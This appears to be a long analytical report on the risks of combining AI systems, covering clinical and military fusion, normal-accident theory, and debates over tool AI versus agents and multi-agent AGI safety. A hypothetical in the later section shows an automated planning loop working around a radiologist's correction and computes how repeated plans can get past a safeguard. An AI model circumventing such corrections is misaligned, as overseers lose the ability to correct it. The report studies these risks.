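*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a product that coordinates separate components for clinical reasoning, talking to the patient and writing up the result. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Doctorina, eight physicians and four ordinary language models each conducted simulated primary-care consultations in Polish, drawn from 150 invented cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians.

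Doctorina's advantage almost disappears against the best single model, Kimi K3, which was right in 78.7% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points in Kimi's favour to 10 points in Doctorina's. Claude Opus 5 alone scored slightly higher than Doctorina on the choice of tests and treatment. Nkansah and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which clinical agent systems were only modestly more accurate than plain models, but in some settings processed more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

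The same data contain a better argument for fusion than Doctorina's own score. In 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, at least one of the four models was right, so all five systems failed in only 8 of the 150 cases. A hospital that ran all five and always knew which one to believe would be right 94.7% of the time, 12.7 points above Doctorina's score. That is an upper limit, because nobody knows in advance which system to believe. In nine cases only one of the five was right, and a vote could easily have rejected its answer. The five systems also failed together far more often than chance would predict, since we would expect one shared failure or fewer if they were independent. Even so, the gap is large enough that a crude method of choosing might improve on Doctorina's score.

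*MDIA* (2026) reports a larger improvement over a single model, using a pipeline of several clinical agents. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical tasks, the pipeline scored 0.627 and the single model GPT-5.4 scored 0.481. OpenAI's specialised product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 0.590, and answers written by physicians scored 0.437. An earlier version of the pipeline scored only 0.522, and the developers reached 0.627 through repeated revision, so much of the benefit came from getting the details of the combination right. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, but the improvement between two versions of the pipeline held up when another company's model graded them.

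### Fused targeting systems

Military advocates of fusion talk mainly about speed. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of people using Maven, the US military's combined display, rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, though he did not name Maven.

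If these claims are right, the saving in staff time must be very large, though neither official gave it in hours. Speed can also reduce one kind of error. A report that a launcher is parked by a bridge may be true at noon and false by two o'clock, so a display that reaches the commander in seconds is less likely to be out of date. However, a count of strikes doesn't show how many of the targets were identified correctly. The medical studies compare each diagnosis with a known answer, but the published claims for Maven include no such comparison. The Maven claims are good evidence that officers want the system and that it is fast, but weak evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

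### When too little integration is the danger

When a combined system is involved in an accident, its advocates can reply that the sources were not connected well enough. Many errors persist after they are found because the correction stays in one system while people act on another. In the emergency department described earlier, the triage tool missed the radiologist's correction because it was in a free-text note. A better connection between the tools would have helped the patient, but separating them would not have.

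The argument gets stronger as the number of separate systems grows. Suppose that staff have to copy each correction by hand into nine other databases and that they succeed 95% of the time with each. If the slips are independent, all nine copies will be right with probability

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63,$$

so more than a third of corrections will leave an old entry behind somewhere. One shared record would need only one correction. This also matters when the databases hold targets. Chatham House cites a *Washington Post* report that the school in Minab, Iran, that a strike hit in February 2026 was on a US target list. It is natural to ask whether some other database already had the building down as a school.

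Stanley makes a related complaint about the Pentagon. Harper reports that Stanley thinks the department is very good at using data tactically but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics with procurement, as it would need to do to prepare for a war lasting months. He was talking about running out of supplies, not striking the wrong building, but in both cases one part of an organisation cannot act on what another part knows.

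The reply is convincing for accidents where somebody had already found the error. It is much less convincing for errors that nobody has noticed, because connected tools pass those on just as quickly. If every tool in the emergency department had read the classifier's output the moment it appeared, all of them would have had the wrong label before the radiologist looked at the X-ray.

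## The case that joined systems fail in ways their parts do not

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

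The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that interactions between the plant's parts caused the accident. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems will have accidents like this however good their parts and operators are. Advocates of data fusion see a connection between two systems as a way to catch errors, but on Perrow's view it also adds a new way for things to go wrong.

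### Why Perrow thought some accidents unavoidable

Perrow called these events system accidents, or normal accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, explains that they differ from ordinary component failures in that the designers did not anticipate how the failures would interact. A burst tyre that sends a car off the road is an ordinary failure, because car designers know what a burst tyre does.

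Two properties make system accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts have little slack between them, so a change in one soon changes the others. Perrow thought a system was dangerous when it had both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion over course requirements can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough that engineers know what will happen if it gives way.

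Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. If any tool can affect any other, *n* tools form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 10 pairs for five tools and 435 for thirty, before counting effects that involve three tools or more. A hospital can test thirty tools one at a time, but it can hardly test every pair under every condition.

Coupling determines how much time people have. Suppose that staff in the emergency department notice a wrong fracture label after 30 minutes on average, and that they are equally likely to notice it at any moment. If the next tool acts *d* minutes after the label appears, the chance that somebody corrects the label first is

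$$1 - e^{-d/30}.$$

Staff catch 86% of wrong labels in time when the delay is an hour but 3% when it is a minute, even though they are equally observant in both cases.

The usual remedy is to add a backup or an alarm, but Perrow pointed out that this adds parts and therefore interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Princeton University Press's description of a later edition of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Perrow concluded that people should not build a system that is both complex and tightly coupled if an accident would be catastrophic.

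He called such accidents normal, but not because they are frequent. Death is normal too, he wrote, though each of us dies only once. The theory is hard to test because a long run without accidents doesn't refute it.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen without anything breaking, whereas Perrow's accidents begin with something that breaks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so they wrote software that shut down the engines on receiving it. The craft fell to the surface even though the legs and the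 software had both worked as specified.

Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety depends on how the parts interact and on their surroundings, so it is a property of the whole system. An engineer can learn whether a valve is reliable by examining it, but not whether the plant is safe.

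The distinction applies to the emergency department. Suppose the makers of the fracture classifier define "simple" as a break into two clean pieces, while the makers of the triage tool assume that "simple" means the patient can wait. A clean break can still press on an artery and cut off the blood to a hand. The classifier correctly labels the break simple, the triage tool correctly puts simple breaks at the bottom of the list, and the patient loses the use of the hand. A second classifier would not help, because it would also correctly label the break simple.

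People can produce the same result. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, separate groups had made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision seemed reasonable to the group that made it, but the group did not know how it affected the other decisions.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was right about the danger but too pessimistic about the remedies, because he considered only redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, add slack between its parts, or fit an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous combination. They also don't have to foresee every accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

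This is a more useful position than Perrow's, though it can be just as strict. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* applies this kind of safety engineering to nuclear command and concludes that AI should not be used there, because nobody can give adequate assurance that it is safe. A hospital has more room to experiment. But the Mars crash shows only that working parts can combine to cause harm, not how often they do.

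### Dependencies that nobody recorded

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe the costs that build up when engineers connect learned models quickly and put off maintenance. In ordinary software, programmers can often change one module without affecting the rest, because a specification defines what the module must do. People use machine learning when they can't write that specification. A model's behaviour therefore depends on its data, and the boundary between modules is much weaker.

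Sculley and colleagues call the result "changing anything changes everything". When one input to a model changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. Improving one model can even make a combination of models worse. In the fracture detector example described earlier, RBfracture missed 53 injuries on its own, and RBfracture and BoneView together missed 33. Suppose an update lets RBfracture find 17 injuries that BoneView was already catching, but makes it miss 7 that only RBfracture had caught. RBfracture would then miss 43 injuries instead of 53, and its makers could truthfully advertise a better product, but a hospital running both detectors would miss 40 instead of 33.

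Stacking corrections causes a related problem. Building a small model to adjust an existing model's output is often quicker than training a new one, and engineers may then build another adjustment on top of that. Suppose the hospital finds that the classifier's scores for elbows are about twice as high as they should be, and has the triage tool halve them. A year later the classifier's makers fix the fault. When the chance of a fracture is 60%, the classifier now correctly gives 60%, but the triage tool still cuts it to 30%. The fix leaves the hospital worse off until somebody remembers to remove the correction. Sculley and colleagues warn that in a long stack, improving any one model may make the whole system worse, so engineers end up unable to improve anything.

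Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its makers' knowledge "undeclared consumers". In the hospital, a programmer who needs a quick sign of how busy the surgeons will be might have the bed-forecasting tool read the fracture classifier's labels from the shared record. The classifier's makers don't know about this, so when they later rename a category, the bed forecast goes wrong in another department. Access controls would prevent this. Giving the bed tool a frozen copy of the labels would also help, although the copy would go out of date.

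Old connections can be just as dangerous. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. Woods (2025), in *When AI agents misbehave*, points to a larger failure, the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which one breakdown disabled important services for many organisations that thought they were unrelated.

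These are engineers' accounts of problems they have met, without counts of how often each one happens. They do show that a hospital can have tight coupling without choosing it or knowing about it.

### Reaching catastrophe without a scheming agent

A delayed operation or a trading loss is far less severe than the disasters that worry AI safety researchers. Three well-known works try to explain how AI could cause such disasters without a single system that plots against people, although one of them does so in only part of its argument.

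In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from what people want. A police force can measure reported crime, but it wants to prevent crime. Machine learning is good at achieving anything people can measure over a short time, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep what works. Software used by the police could therefore lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as the system became harder to understand, they would hand that job to machines too, and those machines would also need a measurable goal. Companies, investors and legislators would all lose control this way, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that things had gone wrong.

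That is the first half of the essay. The second half includes a passage that sounds much like Perrow, in which a few automated systems fail during a war or natural disaster, their failures make the disturbance larger, and more systems fail as conditions move further from what they were trained on. But this half assumes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and Christiano distinguishes it from a normal accident because those systems would still be there afterwards. Only the first half supports the claim that catastrophe needs no scheming, and even there the software works out how to persuade and manage people, which is far beyond what a fracture classifier does.

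*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) focuses on processes rather than the agents who carry them out. Critch calls a process "robust agent-agnostic" if it keeps going whoever performs each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if one member wanders off, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. His main example is competition between companies. In one story companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In both, slower companies fall behind, the automated ones trade mostly with each other, regulators can't keep up, and production eventually uses up resources that people need to live. Shutting down or correcting any one company would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

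Critch connects this to Perrow. He suggests that tight coupling is itself such a process, because engineers often patch the problems of one tight connection by adding another.

Owners could bring about their own starvation through the instructions they give their software. It is fair to object that software which keeps serving its owners would not let them starve, so some of it must already be pursuing the wrong goal. But a board that fears falling behind may tell its software to stop asking for approval, and every other board may do the same while wishing that nobody had to. It is much less clear that people would keep doing this while their food ran out, because governments have often forced competitors to accept limits when the damage was obvious.

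Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that have each promised to answer an attack with total retaliation. The war begins when one country's detection system malfunctions. In a second version, people watch the displays, but the war still begins because they have orders to retaliate against any attack they see there.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across a network. They add that AI agents can together produce a disaster even if each serves its own users well and their aims are similar. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested whether it could still answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%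 by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of about 6% at each step, which a person checking a single rewrite could easily overlook. The model was already old, and today's models would probably lose less, but any constant loss compounds in the same way.

Their best real example of speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify a shock faster than people can respond. It does little to show that the damage has to last, because prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

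Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility that harmful goals or abilities could emerge from large numbers of narrow AI systems, the case most relevant to this report. They call this speculative and describe current understanding of it as "rudimentary at best".

### One path from a small error to a large harm

The argument is easier to judge when its assumptions are considered separately. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that predicts which patients will get worse, and a new infection has begun to spread.

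| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An update gives older patients with the infection scores that are slightly too low | The company's test data contain few such patients |
| Hundreds of hospitals underrate the same patients | They use the same product and install the update within days |
| Hospitals plan for too few beds, staff and supplies | Their planning tools use the scores, directly or through shared records |
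| Shortages cause new errors faster than staff correct old ones | Each error leads to at least one more, on average, before someone stops it |
| Managers wait, because their displays agree | The displays depend on the same scores, and nobody makes an independent count |
| Hospitals can't work without the tools | They no longer have the staff or skills to do so |
| The harm spreads and lasts | Other institutions rely on the same figures, or are failing too |

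The early assumptions are plausible. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues that when one company supplies a model to many hospitals, they all inherit its thresholds and limits, so their failures can be correlated. Sculley and colleagues report that hidden connections between tools are common in their experience. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, uses the term "failure cascade" for linked failures that pass through a system with few chances to intervene. He developed the concept from the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber car, then used it to analyse 40 interviews with regulators, clinicians and others who work on healthcare AI. Interviews can show what experienced people worry about, but not how often it happens.

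Most of the path depends on whether errors multiply. If each error leads to *R* more on average, one original error produces a total of

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

errors, as long as *R* is below 1. When *R* is 0.5 the total is 2, and when it is 0.9 the total is 10. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and errors tend to go on spreading until something outside the process stops them. So a modest loss of slack can change the outcome completely. In the model that Pan and colleagues fitted to driverless cars, the equivalent of *R* is α/β, the immediate effect of an error divided by the speed at which the effect fades. No comparable figure exists for a whole hospital, let alone for hundreds of them.

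All seven assumptions have to hold together. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the path's probability would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. Someone who shares Perrow's view can reply that this is only one of very many paths. With 100 such paths, all independent, the chance that at least one happens would be 54%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The paths are unlikely to be independent, because nearly all of them depend on hospitals being unable to work without the tools. A hospital that regularly practises working without them would have the equivalent of Leveson's lifeboat, because it would block most of the paths at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

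### Organisations that rarely fail

In the same year that Perrow published his book, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They accepted that theory and experience both supported the idea of normal accidents, but named three organisations that seemed to be exceptions: air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

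Aircraft carrier crews land jets on a short, moving deck, often at night. The researchers found that leaders treated safety and performance as equally important, that crews rehearsed emergencies until the right response was automatic, and that at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. People learned from stories and simulations because learning from real accidents would do too much harm. If ordinary people can run such a system for decades, accidents do not seem inevitable.

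According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Culture can't explain all of that fall, because the Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing systems, and the counts aren't adjusted for how much it flew.

Dulac and colleagues object that these systems are not the kind Perrow wrote about. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with few links between them and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. Both are safe largely because people removed the coupling. If that is right, the Berkeley research supports Perrow's diagnosis and contradicts only his pessimism. Critch wants AI developers to learn from high-reliability organisations.

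The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known answer in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He looked for a case that should have favoured the Berkeley researchers and chose the US nuclear forces, which had ample money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. No accidental nuclear war had happened, but Sagan found many close calls in the records, including the false missile alarm of 1979. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a Minnesota base shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for aircraft to launch instead. Pilots were already taxiing aircraft with nuclear weapons when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

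Sagan also disputed the methods that were supposed to keep such organisations safe. He argued that backups make a system harder to understand, and that people take less care when they believe someone else is checking. Organisations learn badly from near misses because those involved have reason to hide them or blame a junior colleague, and secrecy keeps others from learning the lesson. Hospitals and armed forces both have this problem. The Berkeley researchers could reply that somebody stopped each of Sagan's close calls.

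A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when a system has had more chances to fail. Carrier crews make thousands of landings a year, so a low accident rate is strong evidence. For nuclear war, we have only about 77 years of evidence, counted from when a second country acquired the weapons. If an event has not happened in *n* years, we can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* a year with 95% confidence, which here is 3.9%. The record is therefore compatible with an accidental war about every 26 years. Most combined AI systems have run for only a few years, so their clean records are even weaker evidence about rare disasters.

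### What would count against the argument

Perrow's theory can look better supported than it is, because anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for unexpected interactions will usually find some. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), for example, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez*, all of which happened after he wrote, had borne out his warnings perfectly. A fair test would first have people rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records, and then compare accident rates for the same amount of activity. Perrow would be wrong if the complex, tightly coupled systems had no higher rates than the others.

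One of Perrow's predictions failed. Just before 2000, he called the Y2K problem, in which old programs might read the year 2000 as 1900, the "quintessential" normal accident. Very little went wrong that January. Either the connections between computers were looser than he thought, or the enormous effort to fix the programs had worked. The second explanation is more consistent with his account of the danger, but it still counts against the claim that such accidents are unavoidable.

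Leveson's view and the software version are easier to test because they concern everyday performance. A hospital would have little reason to pay for tests of the combined system if tools that pass their own tests nearly always worked well together, if updates to one tool rarely harmed another, or if harmful errors did not become more common as hospitals added connections. Hospitals could collect much of this evidence from their own logs, and a few experiments on combined tools have begun to provide it.

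The strongest evidence for or against the catastrophic version of this argument would come from measuring how errors grow or die out in large networks of AI systems. If errors consistently died out, even when the systems were fast and shared the same underlying models, the argument would lose its central step, in which small errors grow into large harm. The argument would also be weaker if institutions quickly returned to manual work after real outages, with little lasting damage.

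## Whether a collection of tools comes to behave like an agent

An accident like Three Mile Island can happen without anything in the system pursuing a goal. Critics of Drexler's services model worry instead that people will start with bounded tools and end up with something that pursues a goal of its own. People could replace the tools with agents, or the tools could act like a single agent once somebody connects them.

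The change from tool to agent can be very small. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began to argue that AI could stay in what he called tool mode. He said most software first calculates which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the result to its user, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, but that separation would also let them turn a tool into an agent by changing only the second step.

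### Why people turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect people to make that change. One is that agents earn more. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the tools and five for the person who approves it. Removing the person makes it twice as fast. If engineers then make the tools ten times faster, the decision takes 5.5 minutes with the person and half a minute without, so removing the person now makes it 11 times faster. In general, if the person takes a share *h* of the original time, faster tools alone can never speed up the decision by more than

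$$\frac{1}{h},$$

a result known as Amdahl's law. The better the tools get, the more an institution gains by dropping the person.

The person may also contribute less as the tools improve. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, players at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they picked among the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from human decisions, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

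The other reason is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale at which "wait" becomes "operate". To place that point within a thousandth of the scale, it needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen examples. If it can choose the examples, it needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. Each test halves the range, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

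The economic argument is stronger than the learning argument. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, and most of them have no effect outside the computer. A fracture classifier that picks its own training images from an archive may improve greatly without gaining any power over patients. So the learning argument gives developers a reason to let programs make choices during training, but a much weaker reason to let them act freely in a hospital.

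Keeping a system in tool mode has limits too. Navigation apps only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that the apps change traffic and, as Gwern notes, can make it worse. If nurses always take the patient at the top of a ranked list, the ranking determines who waits, even if the hospital calls it advice.

### Ngo's objections to the services model

In *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) raised the concern that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them well enough to compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

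Ngo's example of a task that doesn't divide well was the post he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which had formed over many conversations and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. AI systems might still have separate parts, but Ngo expected training to find better divisions than people could design or even understand. Calling the parts services means very little once training decides what each one does. We could call each lobe of the human brain a service too, and together the lobes would still be as dangerous as any other agent.

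Drexler argued in his 2019 report that separate parts would still outperform a single system, because no single training process suits every task. For example, a car that learns only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, so it would do better to use a model of human behaviour that developers trained elsewhere. This argument was sensible at the time, but it is weaker now that a single language model can learn about roads, playgrounds and much else from the same body of text.

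Ngo also thought that superhuman AI would probably be an agent with open-ended goals because people, the only general intelligence we know, are such agents. Drexler's fullest reply is *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. It argues that evolution selected organisms for survival, which shaped everything about them, while developers select whatever performs tasks well, much as breeders select dogs and cattle for traits that people want. Drexler accepts that AI systems can still act like agents, because they imitate the people in their training data or because a company builds them to maximise profit. But he thinks these causes depend on choices that people can change.

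Drexler adds that the burden of proof is unequal, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some capable designs stay under control. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safe designs are impossible, but it is weak against Gwern and Ngo. They are mainly predicting what competing companies will build, and a safe design doesn't help much if most buyers choose something else.

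### A goal that no part has

*The Resource Frame* recommends organising large tasks into four steps: planning, choice, implementation and feedback. The same steps can produce an agent if nobody supervises them. Suppose a hospital manager wants to cut the average wait in the emergency department to 60 minutes.

1. A planning model reads the target and the latest figures and writes several plans.
2. The manager chooses one, with advice from a model that criticises them.
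3. Other tools carry out the plan, for example by changing the order of patients or asking the wards to free some beds.
4. A feedback program compares the new average with the target, writes a short note and starts the next round.

The manager approves every plan for three months and then lets the critic choose. The planner still stops once it has written its plans, and the critic stops once it has picked one. No part tries to shorten waits for longer than the few seconds it runs. However, the target stays in a file, and every five minutes the feedback program starts another attempt to reach it. The loop as a whole therefore has a lasting goal, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees although neither the thermometer nor the heater could do so alone. A thermostat is harmless because it can only turn the heating on and off, whereas the hospital's loop can do anything that the planner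 generates and the tools permit.

Repetition also makes a weak planner much more effective. If one plan in five works and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If each plan a system tries has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, 100 plans have a 63% chance of producing at least one that does. Suppose a radiologist switches off the fracture classifier because it has been mislabelling elbows. Waiting times rise, the feedback program records the rise, and the planner suggests sending the images to a second detector that has the same fault. The critic predicts shorter waits and approves the plan. The system has then worked around the radiologist's correction, although no part of it aimed to resist her.

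Ngo warned about this kind of component, an "overseer" service that combines the other services. It would be hard to keep bounded because it would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods. He also expected companies to remove chief executives who could no longer improve on the machine's advice, and then to give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

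Drexler is right that a group of agents need not have a single goal. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking and maximises no single goal. But this protects people only while nothing settles the disagreement, and an orchestrator that judges every plan by the same score settles every such disagreement in favour of the higher-scoring plan.

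The loop also helps clarify Drexler's distinction between a will and a tropism, such as the tendency of useful software to spread. A tropism keeps whatever has already succeeded, so it can't accept a loss today for a gain expected next month, as an agent can. A market of separate tools has only tropisms, but a collection guided by a planner can accept such losses, so "tropism" no longer describes its behavior.

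Drexler's open agencies guard against this by leaving the choice of plan to people and limiting each task's budget. In the hospital, this would mean keeping the manager in the second step and giving the loop an end date. These precautions take little effort, but they are easy to drop because, like the manager in the example, someone who has seen three months of good plans has no particular reason to read the next one.

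### General ability spread across many systems

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take the services model as a precedent but are much more worried about it. They suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do what people do, although none can alone. Safety researchers have mostly prepared for one powerful system that one developer can test before release. Nobody could test a patchwork this way, and people might not notice that it had appeared.

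Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and directs Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, Agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results. The group can produce an analysis that no member could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because most jobs don't need the best and most expensive model, and because shared communication standards let agents from different companies find and use one another. The change could be gradual, but a better orchestrator could also suddenly make an existing network far more capable. Such a group might also include people, if agents set the goals and hired humans for narrow tasks.

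However, a system can have general ability without having a general goal. A stock market combines more knowledge than any trader has, but we need not assume that it has a plan. The financial team gets its goal from the client through Agent A and stops when the report is done. The patchwork hypothesis gives a good reason to test groups as well as individual agents, but a network becomes dangerous in the way critics fear only if something, such as the loop in the hospital, also gives it a lasting goal.

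Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, because they expect any single measure to fail.

- **The market's rules.** Agents trade services inside a sandbox, an environment whose connections to the outside world people control. Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, can use only what its role requires, and may have to deposit money that it loses if it causes harm. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it becomes unstable.
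- **Standards for each agent.** An agent must resist manipulation and stop when an authorised person tells it to before it can take part.
- **Monitoring.** Overseers look for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do, and for stable clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core".
- **Law.** Courts can hold a group of agents liable as they hold a company liable, insurers can charge more for risky agents, and regulators can stop any group from gaining too much computing power.

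One of the rules taxes agents for the burdens they place on others. If an agent fills a shared database with repetitive summaries, every other agent must search through them, so an entry that is 95% redundant would carry a high fee. A hospital could apply the same idea to notes that tools copy into the patient record, though some repetition there is useful.

The proposal is closer to Drexler's view than its alarming premise suggests. Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can see and regulate the exchanges between agents even if they can't understand what happens inside an agent. The later paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring that the whole system is safe.

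Most of the plan has not been tested in practice, and it has two serious weaknesses. First, an agent economy is useful only if it can affect the real world, so every useful connection is also a possible leak. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), the source of the sandbox idea, points out that a fully open sandbox is effectively the same as agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and treats this as the default. Second, the rules need a central authority to enforce them, and whoever captured that authority, whether people or the patchwork itself, could switch off the protections.

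### The record to December 2026

Drexler was right that there would be a great many AI systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits him with predicting millions when others imagined one huge system that acted as a unified entity. Companies also still sell specialised tools, such as programs that only look for fractures. But many of the new services are the same general-purpose model given different instructions, which Drexler had not expected.

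Gwern's economic prediction has held up very well. General-purpose models now work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the companies' motives much as Gwern did: agents make business sense because users want them. Even the issue of *Import AI* in which Clark praised Drexler's foresight about services has the title *My agents are working. Are yours?*

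The learning argument has held up less well. Language models acquired most of their knowledge from fixed collections of text that they did not choose. Gwern now notes that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, was already surprisingly good at playing the part of an agent. So tools became agents partly because they had learned to imitate people, which neither the economic nor the learning argument covered.

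Combined systems compete with unified ones much better than critics expected. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes one critic who thought a single agent would beat combined services at most tasks as soon as somebody could build it. In the medical tests described earlier, combined systems did about as well as single models or better. These results support Drexler's view that AI can be structured as combined services. But a language model played every role in Microsoft's panel, so the panel is also evidence for Ngo's view that a general component with a broad understanding of the world would do the hard work.

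Drexler uses the term responsive agency for a system that applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task and otherwise does nothing. Willison (2026) describes "Claws", a new class of personal agents that usually run on the owner's computer and can schedule tasks as well as follow direct instructions. According to *Long-running Agents* (2026), agents can now make progress for days or weeks, recover from failures and resume where they left off, partly by leaving files for later sessions to read. The model in such a system may still respond only when prompted, as Drexler says, but a timer can prompt it indefinitely and the files preserve its aims between sessions, so the system as a whole increasingly fits his critics' description.

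Medicine is moving in the same direction, since Microsoft plans to try its panel with hospital patients. A military display such as Maven could do so too, if its software detected a gap in the picture, sent a drone to fill it and used the new images to choose where to look next. The software would then be operating in a closed loop, even if officers still approved every strike.

Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Services have since taken over a lot of work, but the models behind them have become so general that it is still hard to say which is arriving first.

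### Tests for a combined system

Whether a collection of tools has the properties that make agents dangerous matters more than whether it is "really" an agent. Drexler's 2019 report lists five subgoals from Bostrom: survival, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. People can look for all five in a system's behaviour without understanding how it works internally. In the emergency department, the tests might look like this.

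| Property | What the testers do | Bounded behaviour | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
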